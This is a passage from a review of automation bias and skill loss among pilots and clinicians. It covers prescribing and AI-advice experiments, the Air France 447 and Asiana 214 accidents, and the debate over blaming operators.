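The result is surprising because two people working independently should miss fewer events than one. Someone who misses 1.85 events in six has a 31 percent chance of missing any one of them. Two such people would both miss it about 10 percent of the time, so a pair would make only about 0.6 omission errors. However, the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment therefore shows that adding a busy second person did not help, and a colleague whose only job was to monitor might do better. Skitka reports that errors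 also persisted among real pilots flying in pairs in a separate NASA simulation, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

Professional pilots also took part in an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which used simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. When explaining their decisions, pilots sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. A crew that followed a false warning may therefore sincerely tell an investigator about confirming evidence that never existed.

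### Electronic prescribing

The most direct evidence on drug orders comes from Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student used a simulated order entry system to prescribe for nine hypothetical patients. Every case included one drug that was clearly unsafe for the patient. A pharmacist rated most of these errors as serious and one as potentially lethal.

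The software gave no support for three patients and warned correctly about the unsafe drug for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no warning about the unsafe drug and a false warning about a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time. The researchers told them that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that the reference took precedence.

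The results for all the cases together were as follows:

| Decision support | Prescribed the unsafe drug | Withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct warnings removed most of the dangerous errors. But when the software failed to warn them, students prescribed the unsafe drug in 28.7 percentage points more cases than when they had no software. Inexperience alone cannot explain these omission errors, because the same students did better on their own. False warnings increased commission errors by 56.9 percentage points. Correct support reduced prescribing errors of all kinds by 58.8 percent, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6 percent.

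Some students also overrode the software's correct warnings, often because the patient usually took the drug or because the drug suited the condition they were treating. Lyell and colleagues infer that students had trouble recognizing when the software was right as well as when it was wrong.

The researchers expected harder work to increase automation bias. The simpler cases contained three drugs and six relevant pieces of information, while the complex ones contained eight drugs and 17 pieces. In some of the simpler cases, the system also interrupted students with a dose calculation. Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the number of errors students made with incorrect support. But students without support missed the unsafe drug in 45.8 percent of simple cases and 48.3 percent of complex ones, so the complex cases may not have been much harder. The interruptions may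 have had little effect because students could see from the half-finished order on the screen where they had left off.

Students showed automation bias even when they had only one task. In the 1993 experiments on complacency, by contrast, people who only had to monitor engine gauges caught almost every failure. The tasks differ in how easily a person can check the machine. Anyone who looks at a gauge in its red zone can see the problem, but a prescriber has to think of a possible danger and then look it up in a reference book. People may be tempted to skip that work even without a competing task.

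The 77.8 and 64.3 percent figures do not predict error rates in hospitals. The students were inexperienced, and no patient could be harmed. The support was also wrong in half of the cases where the students had it, and each time it was wrong, it both missed a warning and gave a false one. As in the complacency experiments, these differences from real work could have raised or lowered the rates.

### Giving up a correct answer

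Lyell and colleagues compared groups of cases, so they could not tell which students would have been right without the software. Other researchers record a clinician's answer before and after the advice, and count a "negative consultation" when the clinician gives up a correct answer for wrong advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed such studies in 2012, and ISMP cites their review for a negative consultation rate of 6 to 11 percent.

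This measure is much narrower than Lyell and colleagues' error rates. It leaves out clinicians who were wrong from the start, including any whom the software might have corrected if it had worked. It also applies to people who have already committed to an answer, whereas the students saw each warning while they were still working.

Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Goddard and colleagues in 2014, in which general practitioners said which drugs they would prescribe in a set of clinical scenarios. Wrong advice led a significant number of them to change correct answers to incorrect ones. Their unaided decisions were less accurate in difficult scenarios than in moderately hard ones, but difficulty did not affect how often they followed wrong advice, which matches the result for the students.

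Negative consultations have to be weighed against the errors that advice corrects. If advice spoils 7 decisions in a hypothetical 100 but corrects 15 others, accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, and a hospital would have good reason to keep the software. Seven patients are still worse off than they would have been without it. Software that improves accuracy on average can therefore shift harm from one group of patients to another.

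Reviews also often repeat that wrong advice raises the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 percent. ISMP credits the figure to Goddard and colleagues' 2014 experiment. A recent pathology study credits it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, but ISMP printed it in 2016, so it must be older than that review. If the figure is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, it would raise a 40 percent error rate to about 50 percent, not to 66. The corresponding relative increase in the students' omission errors was 58 percent, so a single figure for all clinical work is of limited use.

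Some evidence comes from the treatment of real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. The clinicians may not have formed an opinion before they saw the computer's reading, in which case accepting it did not require them to abandon a diagnosis of their own.

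### Effort, authority and responsibility

ISMP lists three proposed causes of automation bias. People prefer the course that takes the least mental effort, and deferring to the machine is often the easiest. They may also believe that the machine analyses information better than a person can. They may feel less responsible for a job when a machine is doing it too.

The experiments are better at showing where a decision went wrong than at separating these motives. A person might never look at the contrary evidence, or might see it and give it too little weight. Skitka tried to distinguish between the two by giving 70 students 18 versions of a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each version stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and the students had to choose which engine to shut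 down.

Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. Most chose whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students considered a similar conflict in a car, and their average was −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulations had followed wrong instructions because they did not check the gauges, not because they saw the readings and dismissed them.

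This supports the effort explanation, since the preference for the machine disappeared when the contrary evidence was in plain view. But effort does not explain every case. Students in the aircraft scenario tended to favour either the computer or the gauges, and these preferences cancelled out in the average. The scenarios also gave exact reliabilities, which operators rarely know. The Canadian nurse saw the contrary evidence and rejected it, and some of Manzey and colleagues' participants opened the relevant readings without taking them in.

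Effort could still have influenced the nurse, because noticing a disagreement is easier than resolving it. The prescribing software similarly made accepting a warning easier than overriding it, since students could accept by removing the drug but had to give a reason to override.

The results give less support to the idea that operators believe the machine is superior. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid was right 94 percent of the time in each respect, but students put its accuracy at only about 81 or 82 percent and still followed it too readily. According to the report's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, though the report's text describes the opposite relationship. A busy person who doubts a machine in general may still not question a particular instruction.

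The evidence on responsibility is mostly correlational. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they answered the questionnaire after the task, so some may have decided that the aid was responsible only when they had to account for following it.

Skitka also considered that students might have made these errors because they were biased towards action. The false instructions in the simulation usually called for an action when the gauges implied that none was needed. In later prescribing research, however, false warnings led students to leave out a treatment, which makes a bias towards action less convincing as a general explanation.

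### Attempts to reduce the errors

The crew experiment also tested two kinds of training and a prompt. Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check. Telling students that they must check had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction.

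Training did not reduce omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the journal version of the crew study. A likely reason is that a missing instruction, unlike a false one, gives the operator nothing to question. An operator can prevent omission errors only by continuing to check the instruments when the machine gives no instruction.

Results on accountability are mixed. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But when Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, regardless of their instructions. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful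 pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Airlines and hospitals cannot assume that telling staff they are responsible will make them feel accountable.

Displaying the machine's confidence might help people decide when to check. The nearest evidence comes from Skitka's written scenarios, in which students used the stated reliabilities sensibly. However, they had no other work to do, and the computer and the gauges were equally easy to consult. A confidence figure can also mislead. In the Canadian case, the pharmacy computer could have correctly displayed complete confidence that the staff member had selected diltiazem, but this would not have shown whether the doctor had ordered it.

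Another idea is to have clinicians decide before they see the advice. The clinicians with low rates of negative consultation had already given an answer, which may explain the low rates, but so might the narrower measure or the participants' greater experience. None of the experiments described here compared people who decided first with people who saw the advice immediately.

Lyell and colleagues conclude that attempts to reduce automation bias have had little success. Patient Safety Solutions lists recommendations for hospitals from ISMP Canada that depend less on changing people's attitudes, such as comparing the cabinet's display with the medication record and having a standard way to deal with discrepancies. The nurse in the phenytoin case had already compared the two. A rule to withhold the drug until someone had read the original order would have removed the need to guess which record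 was right.

### Recent studies of AI advice

Newer systems interpret images or discuss a diagnosis, and their output is harder to verify than a gauge reading. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimates. In each session, they assessed half of the images under time pressure.

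The program improved the experts' performance overall, but about 7 percent of consultations were negative. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this is within the 6 to 11 percent range in Goddard and colleagues' review. However, some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the program, because people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice. The experts did not repeat the task without AI, so there is no measure of how often this happened.

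Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. It also increased the experts' general reliance on the program. These findings partly resemble the older prescribing results, in which interruptions and complexity had no measurable effect on how often students followed wrong advice from the software. A study that counts only right and wrong answers could miss an effect on the size of the errors.

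Estimates on a scale also allow researchers to measure partial reliance. A common measure is the weight of advice,

w = (F − I)/(A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the program suggests 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the program's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. They interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a figure one has seen.

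Equal influence is not necessarily a mistake, because averaging two independent estimates often gives a better answer than either. If the two have independent errors and neither is consistently too high or too low, the weight that minimizes the average squared error is

w = s²/(s² + a²),

where s is the typical error of the person and a is that of the machine. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the person is typically off by 10 percentage points and the machine by 5, it rises to 0.8, and a pathologist who gave the program only half of the weight would be relying on it too little. A weight by itself therefore cannot establish bias. The negative consultations are better evidence of harm, although even a sensible policy of averaging will sometimes spoil a correct estimate.

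Experts with more professional experience relied less on the program, as did those who were more confident when working alone. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. But experts who were more confident during the assisted session relied on the program more, so an expert's confidence in an answer is not good evidence that the expert reached it independently.

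*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also gave partial protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones.

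These losses are far larger than one might expect from the 7 percent figure, but the studies measured different things. The mammogram figures compare accuracy on cases with wrong suggestions to accuracy on cases with right ones, so part of the drop comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. Experience reduced the damage in both studies, but it does not protect as clearly against complacency. Experts can use their knowledge of the subject to recognize a doubtful suggestion, but they may still fail to look at a gauge.

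Language models explain their advice instead of giving only a number or a category. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong. This agrees with older work on simpler machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong diagnosis as a bare label and as a well-written explanation, and compare how often they accepted each.

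## Loss of practice and the difficulty of taking over

An operator who notices that a machine has failed and rejects its advice still has to do the machine's work. Bainbridge expected this to go badly because operators lose skill without practice and don't have an up-to-date understanding of the process. Accident investigators have since documented that operators also have difficulty when the machine's behavior surprises them.

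These problems look alike to an observer because in each case a person takes over and performs badly. Suppose an aircraft is getting too slow. A pilot whose skill has decayed notices this but corrects it clumsily. A pilot with poor awareness of the situation could correct it well but has not noticed the speed falling. A surprised pilot may notice but still hesitate, because the autothrottle is supposed to prevent it. Practice at flying by hand is an obvious remedy for decayed skill, but it helps less when a pilot has misunderstood the autothrottle.

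It also matters whether the operator ever had the skill. Someone who performs badly after years of supervising a machine may have forgotten how to do the job or may never have learned it.

### What fades and what lasts

Before cockpits became highly automated, researchers were already studying how pilots lose their skills. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly proficiently on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still scanned the instruments and moved the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the thinking involved, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations.

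Airline pilots do not stop flying for four months. They can switch the automation off for practice, and their procedures require them to check what it does, which might maintain their thinking skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They put 16 working airline pilots, averaging 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A second pilot, working for the experimenters, carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

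To test handling, the experimenters had the pilots fly a programmed route in three ways: with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director's cues, and by hand without them. During the arrival, pilots strayed by more than 10 knots from 8 percent of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23 percent by hand with the flight director and 15 percent by hand without it. The differences were not statistically significant, though a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate effect. Pilots did worse in the missed approach, when they abandoned the landing and climbed away. They strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues still judged these skills mostly intact. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

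The pilots did much worse at navigation. The experimenters took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Four missed a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud. Only one pilot finished without any of these errors. Most of the serious mistakes occurred when pilots stopped consulting the chart and stopped working out what came next, which the computer normally does.

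The experimenters also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults:

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Result | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed from their altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
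| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, so their trouble was mainly with what to do next rather than with attention. In the airspeed failure, half of them set off the stall warning no more than twice, and the other half set it off 4 to 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

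An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time with full automation and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but pilots who are less careful in general might also daydream more and navigate worse, even if their skills had not faded.

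The study did not measure decline directly, because the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. Decay is a good explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 pilots reported considerable early training. It is a weaker explanation for the instrument failures, because three pilots did not report much training of that kind.

Casner and colleagues compare their handling results with a 2010 study of airline pilots by Ebbatson and colleagues, which also found some rustiness but few operationally significant errors. In Inside Science, Casner likened hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bike, which people keep once they have learned them well. These findings qualify Bainbridge's expectation that physical skills would fade. They also depend on good initial training, so they may not apply to future pilots who learn with more automation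 from the start.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the flight computers received conflicting readings.

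| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust (Airbus's autothrottle). The aircraft rolls to the right, and the copilot in the right seat steers left and pulls the nose up. |
| 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
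| 46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying sets maximum thrust and continues to raise the nose. |
| 97 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls, losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilots faced what the BEA calls a "simple" loss of airspeed information. They could have kept a suitable pitch and thrust and followed a procedure written for it. The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all the displays agreed again within about a minute. By then the aircraft was leaving the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly.

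When the automation disengaged, the pilots had to fly an aircraft that behaved differently from the one they were used to. Because the speed readings were in doubt, the control system had switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which removed the protection that normally keeps the aircraft from stalling. The displays showed this change and several other effects of the fault, but no message identified unreliable airspeed as the cause. The flight director's bars disappeared and then came back, at one point showing a command to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them.

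The stall warning became misleading. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. On at least two occasions the pilot seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the warning.

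Neither copilot mentioned a stall. The pilot flying may have thought they were going too fast, since he said he had the impression that they had speed and then reduced the thrust to idle. The BEA also suggests that he may not have understood what alternate law meant and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. The recorders clearly show his words and control movements, but these explanations of what he was thinking are inferences.

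The BEA listed among the causes the crew's control inputs and failure to diagnose the stall, the missing airspeed message, the flight director's indications, the weak stall warning and the startling way the event began. It did not list complacency or too much trust in the autopilot. In the earlier airspeed failures in cruise that investigators studied, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant, and none applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. However, they did not deviate far from their flight paths, so the failure was survivable even without the correct procedure.

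Air France 447 is weak evidence that pilots lose their manual flying skills. The copilots had never trained to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there, and their limited stall training was at low altitude. They could not learn these skills on ordinary flights, because airlines require the autopilot at those heights. The BEA said that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic airmanship, but its evidence about this crew mostly concerns skills they had not acquired.

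In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, 15 of the 16 pilots also let a false airspeed take them as far as a stall warning, but 14 lowered the nose when they first heard it. These pilots knew they were in an experiment and were less likely to be frightened than the Air France crew. This suggests that surprise was an important part of the Air France accident, though the aircraft and the circumstances differed too much for a firm conclusion.

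### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flying as Asiana Airlines flight 214 became too slow on its approach to San Francisco in good weather and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The automation did not return control to the pilots with an alarm. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the pilot flying was a captain in training on the 777 and the pilot monitoring was on his first flight as an instructor.

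Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above its proper descent path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, but the autopilot began to climb because the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft's current altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

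When the aircraft was 500 feet above the airport, it had just slowed to the intended 137 knots, which on its own would have been reassuring. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. Either sign should have made the crew abandon the landing. They realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late.

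The Christian Science Monitor's *Asiana Airlines Flight 214 'black boxes' detail San Francisco crash landing* reports that, according to preliminary recorder data, the first call for more speed came 7 seconds before impact. The stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, started 3 seconds later.

The pilot flying had expected the autothrottle to control the speed, so pulling the levers to idle was a mode error. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off during a visual approach and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and maintained 137 knots, and the error might have been harmless, but the two "off" periods did not overlap.

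AOPA, a US pilots' association, reports that the pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, said that the documentation did not make the behaviour clear. A participant in the investigation, writing for Informa Markets, recalls that the instructor who taught the captain's class did not understand the behaviour either. Four years later, the same writer asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up from HOLD, and the captain got the answer wrong. These are anecdotes, but they make it hard to blame the error on one pilot's poor memory.

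The NTSB still named the crew's actions as the probable cause: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and abandoned the landing too late. The contributing factors it listed included fatigue, poor communication, supervision and training in visual approaches, and complex automation that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. It attributed the poor monitoring to reliance on automation, but also to expectancy, workload and fatigue. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, put the point about reliance more strongly, saying that the crew "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand", according to GBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014).

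Lack of practice played some part too. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use all available automation and did not encourage manual flying on ordinary flights. The NTSB thought more manual flying during the pilot's 777 training would most likely have helped him notice the falling speed and add power. Nobody can test that judgement, and it concerns a pilot who was still learning the aircraft. As with Air France 447, the investigators found clearer evidence of too little training than of lost skill.

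The NTSB wanted pilots to fly manually more often, but it also wanted a new automated alert. The 777 already had a low-speed warning, which its designers had intended for cruise. The NTSB proposed one for landing that would account for the aircraft's height and the time its engines need to respond.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In both accidents the automation had been doing much of the work. According to a common theory, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. The reasoning is close to Bainbridge's. An operator who only receives information from a machine still has to interpret it, choose an action and carry it out, and so stays aware of the process and gets some practice. If the machine also chooses and carries out the action, the operator has less work on a normal day but is less prepared to take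 over when the machine stops.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments and reported this trade-off. This was useful because individual experiments on the subject often disagree.

Even if the trade-off is real, less automation is not necessarily safer. Suppose a machine fails in 10 of every 100,000 tasks. With moderate automation, operators make errors in 2 percent of routine tasks and 20 percent of failures. With high automation, they make errors in 1 percent of routine tasks and 60 percent of failures. High automation cuts the expected total from about 2,002 errors to 1,006, but raises the number during failures from 2 to 6. High automation is the better choice unless an error during a failure does more than 250 times as much harm as a routine one. That is quite possible in a cockpit, where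 a routine error may be a brief deviation from the assigned speed and an error during a failure may destroy the aircraft.

Researchers disagree about how far the theory applies outside the laboratory. David Kaber questioned its usefulness to designers, partly because results varied so much between experiments. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning, also responding to Kaber, were more sceptical. They argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so experimental data may not predict how people will perform in them. They preferred to base design principles on observations of complex work.

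In 2020 the same two researchers reported that they had not found the trade-off in realistic work. One possibility is that trained crews with alarms, procedures and colleagues may make up for what each member loses to automation, in which case the theory would apply only to simpler settings. Another is that the research missed a real effect, since realistic studies tend to have few crews and a lot of variation between them. The result would then not be evidence against the theory.

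A later exchange dealt with what counts as an automation failure, a question that matters for both accidents. On Air France 447, the probes failed, and the autopilot then disconnected as designed. On Asiana 214, nothing in the autothrottle broke, but it did not do what the pilot expected. In many laboratory experiments, by contrast, the aid misses a fault or gives a wrong diagnosis. A theory about performance "when automation fails" could be right about wrong diagnoses but explain little about how a crew performs when the automation is working as designed. If its supporters count every bad surprise as a failure, they can explain more accidents, but they also need experiments that include such surprises.

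### Asking pilots to fly by hand

Regulators have mostly responded to worries about lost skill by asking for more practice. The FAA issued an alert on manual flying in 2013 and included the subject in its 2022 advice to airlines. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB cited a recent change in US regulations that supported regular manual flight. The BEA had recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in recognizing a stall and recovering from it by hand, including at high altitude.

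Hand flying an ordinary departure exercises control of the aircraft, the skill that held up best in Casner and colleagues' simulator study. If the pilot leaves the flight director on, as most pilots in the study did when they practised, it exercises little else, because the pilot only has to follow the cues. Casner and colleagues doubted that this was enough to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp. They also found no significant link between recent practice and handling performance during the arrival or the approach, although the sample was small.

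Practicing navigation and diagnosis would require different exercises. A pilot might work out the descent before consulting the computer, or navigate by beacon for part of a flight. Casner and colleagues suggest that computer-based simulators could maintain such skills without the cost of a full simulator. They also propose that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but are unsure whether people can keep this up when the system seldom fails.

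Surprise is harder to train for. The BEA pointed out that simulator sessions follow a script, so pilots more or less know which failure is coming. The two Air France copilots had done an exercise on unreliable airspeed about four and six months before the accident. In that exercise, the instruments gave conflicting readings but set off no warnings. On the real flight, warnings and messages came in quick succession, so repeating the exercise might not have helped.

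Manual practice also has drawbacks. It gives the other pilot more to monitor, and scheduling it during busy arrivals may lead to more errors. Researchers would need to compare similar pilots with different amounts of practice to find out whether it works, and test them on unexpected failures as well as on smooth flying. A drop in accidents after the FAA's advice would not be enough to show that practice works, because aircraft and training have changed over the same years.

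### Hospitals when the computers stop

Hospital staff face a similar problem during a computer outage. Those who normally rely on order entry software and bar-code scanning have to write orders on paper, calculate doses and match drugs to patients by eye.

Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the liquid on the shelf contains 24 mg per millilitre. The dose is 18 × 15 = 270 mg, so the nurse needs 270/24 = 11.25 ml. The arithmetic is easy, but a nurse who uses the child's weight in pounds, about 40, will get 600 mg, more than twice the right dose. A misplaced decimal point turns 11.25 ml into 112.5. A nurse who calculates doses every day would probably find that volume absurd, while one who has always taken the figure from a screen may have less sense of what is normal.

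Dose calculation is more like the navigation tasks in the simulator than like steering, so the aviation results suggest that skill at it would fade without practice. This is only an analogy, and there is much less direct evidence from hospitals than from cockpits. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study made many errors without decision support, but they were still learning to prescribe, so their results do not measure lost skill.

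Errors during real outages would also be hard to interpret. The computer may hold the only current list of a patient's drugs, so a nurse with excellent arithmetic could still repeat a dose that a colleague had already given. Unfamiliar paper forms and delays would add more errors. A better test would give the same paper-based tasks, with complete records, to experienced nurses who have used dosing software for years and to similar nurses who still calculate by hand. Retesting the software users after a few weeks of practice would help show whether they had lost a skill they could quickly recover.

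## Why operator errors lead to calls for more automation

After the Asiana crash, the NTSB asked for more manual flying and a new automated alert. The proposed cycle depends on organizations preferring responses like the alert because they see the operator as the weak part of the system. Critics of automation have claimed for decades that organizations have this preference, but there is less evidence for it than for complacency or automation bias.

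### The argument and its critics

In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) wrote that people typically attribute about 75 percent of incidents to human error, and that this belief leads designers to add technology that removes operators or restricts what they can do. Woods and colleagues regard an erroneous action as a symptom, so they want investigations to start with it, not end there.

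The 75 percent figure depends on where investigators stop looking for causes. In the phenytoin case, an investigator who stopped at the pharmacy would record human error, because a staff member chose the wrong drug. One who went on to examine the drug list, which mixed brand and generic names, might record a design fault. Another might blame hospital policy for not requiring the order to state what the drug was for. The event is the same in each case, so a count of human errors partly reflects how investigators work.

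At least one manufacturer, Airbus, reasoned the way Woods and colleagues describe. According to 99% Invisible's *Children of the Magenta (Automation Paradox, pt. 1)*, a podcast episode about Air France 447, jet engines had made aircraft much more reliable by the 1970s, and researchers were attributing most accidents to people. Airbus thought it could make flying safer by automating more of the work. Bernard Ziegler, who led the design, said he was building an aircraft his concierge could fly.

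William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, popularized the idea of a cycle of skill loss and automation with *The Human Factor*, his 2014 Vanity Fair essay on Air France 447. In a podcast, he says that automation erodes pilots' skills or keeps them from developing any "in the first place", and that the lack of skill leads to more automation. He calculated that the Air France captain had logged 346 flying hours in six months but had controlled the aircraft himself for only about four of them, during take-offs and landings. The copilots would have had even less time at the controls.

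Four hours is very little practice, but hours of practice do not measure skill, and most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study handled the aircraft adequately despite little practice. The Air France copilots had never trained for a stall at high altitude, so the accident fits the part of Langewiesche's statement about skills that pilots never acquired better than the part about skills that eroded.

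AVweb's *Debate Over Air France 447 Crash Continues Among Pilots* reports that Patrick Smith, a pilot who writes about flying, agreed with much of the essay but rejected the suggestion that modern pilots only operate computers. He argued that the job now requires new skills that matter just as much as the old ones.

Langewiesche told 99% Invisible that the crew were "hideously incompetent" and that he thought nobody would dispute it. Nadine Sarter, an engineer at the University of Michigan who co-wrote *Behind Human Error*, disagreed. She replied that the pilots had every reason to keep the flight safe, so she wanted to know whether they had lacked information or training. She also thinks that responding with more automation would be a mistake, and would rather have automation that gives pilots better feedback about what it is doing. Both nevertheless believe that automation has made flying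 safer. Langewiesche says that accidents involving pilots and automation now stand out because there are hardly any others.

Nicholas Carr extended the argument to other professions, including medicine, in *The Glass Cage*, a book he also published in 2014. One objection is that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. An airline pilot needs to navigate by radio beacon only when the flight computer is unavailable. Judging the harm from a faded skill therefore requires an estimate of how often people will need it and how much damage they will do without it.

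### Why operators get the blame

Woods and colleagues give four reasons why people blame operators. The simplest is that the operator is present when the harm occurs. A nurse gives the wrong drug at a known time and place, while the designer of the confusing screen the nurse used may have finished it years earlier.

The causes behind the operator's action are also harder to trace than the action itself. After a medication error, a hospital can interview the nurse the same day, but to find out why the screen was confusing, it may need old versions of the software, purchasing records and accounts from people who have since left.

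Operators also usually catch problems, which makes the system look safe by design. If nurses notice confusing entries on a cabinet's screen every week and sort them out by phone, managers see a cabinet that works. When one nurse misses a confusing entry, the nurse's mistake seems to be the only thing that went wrong.

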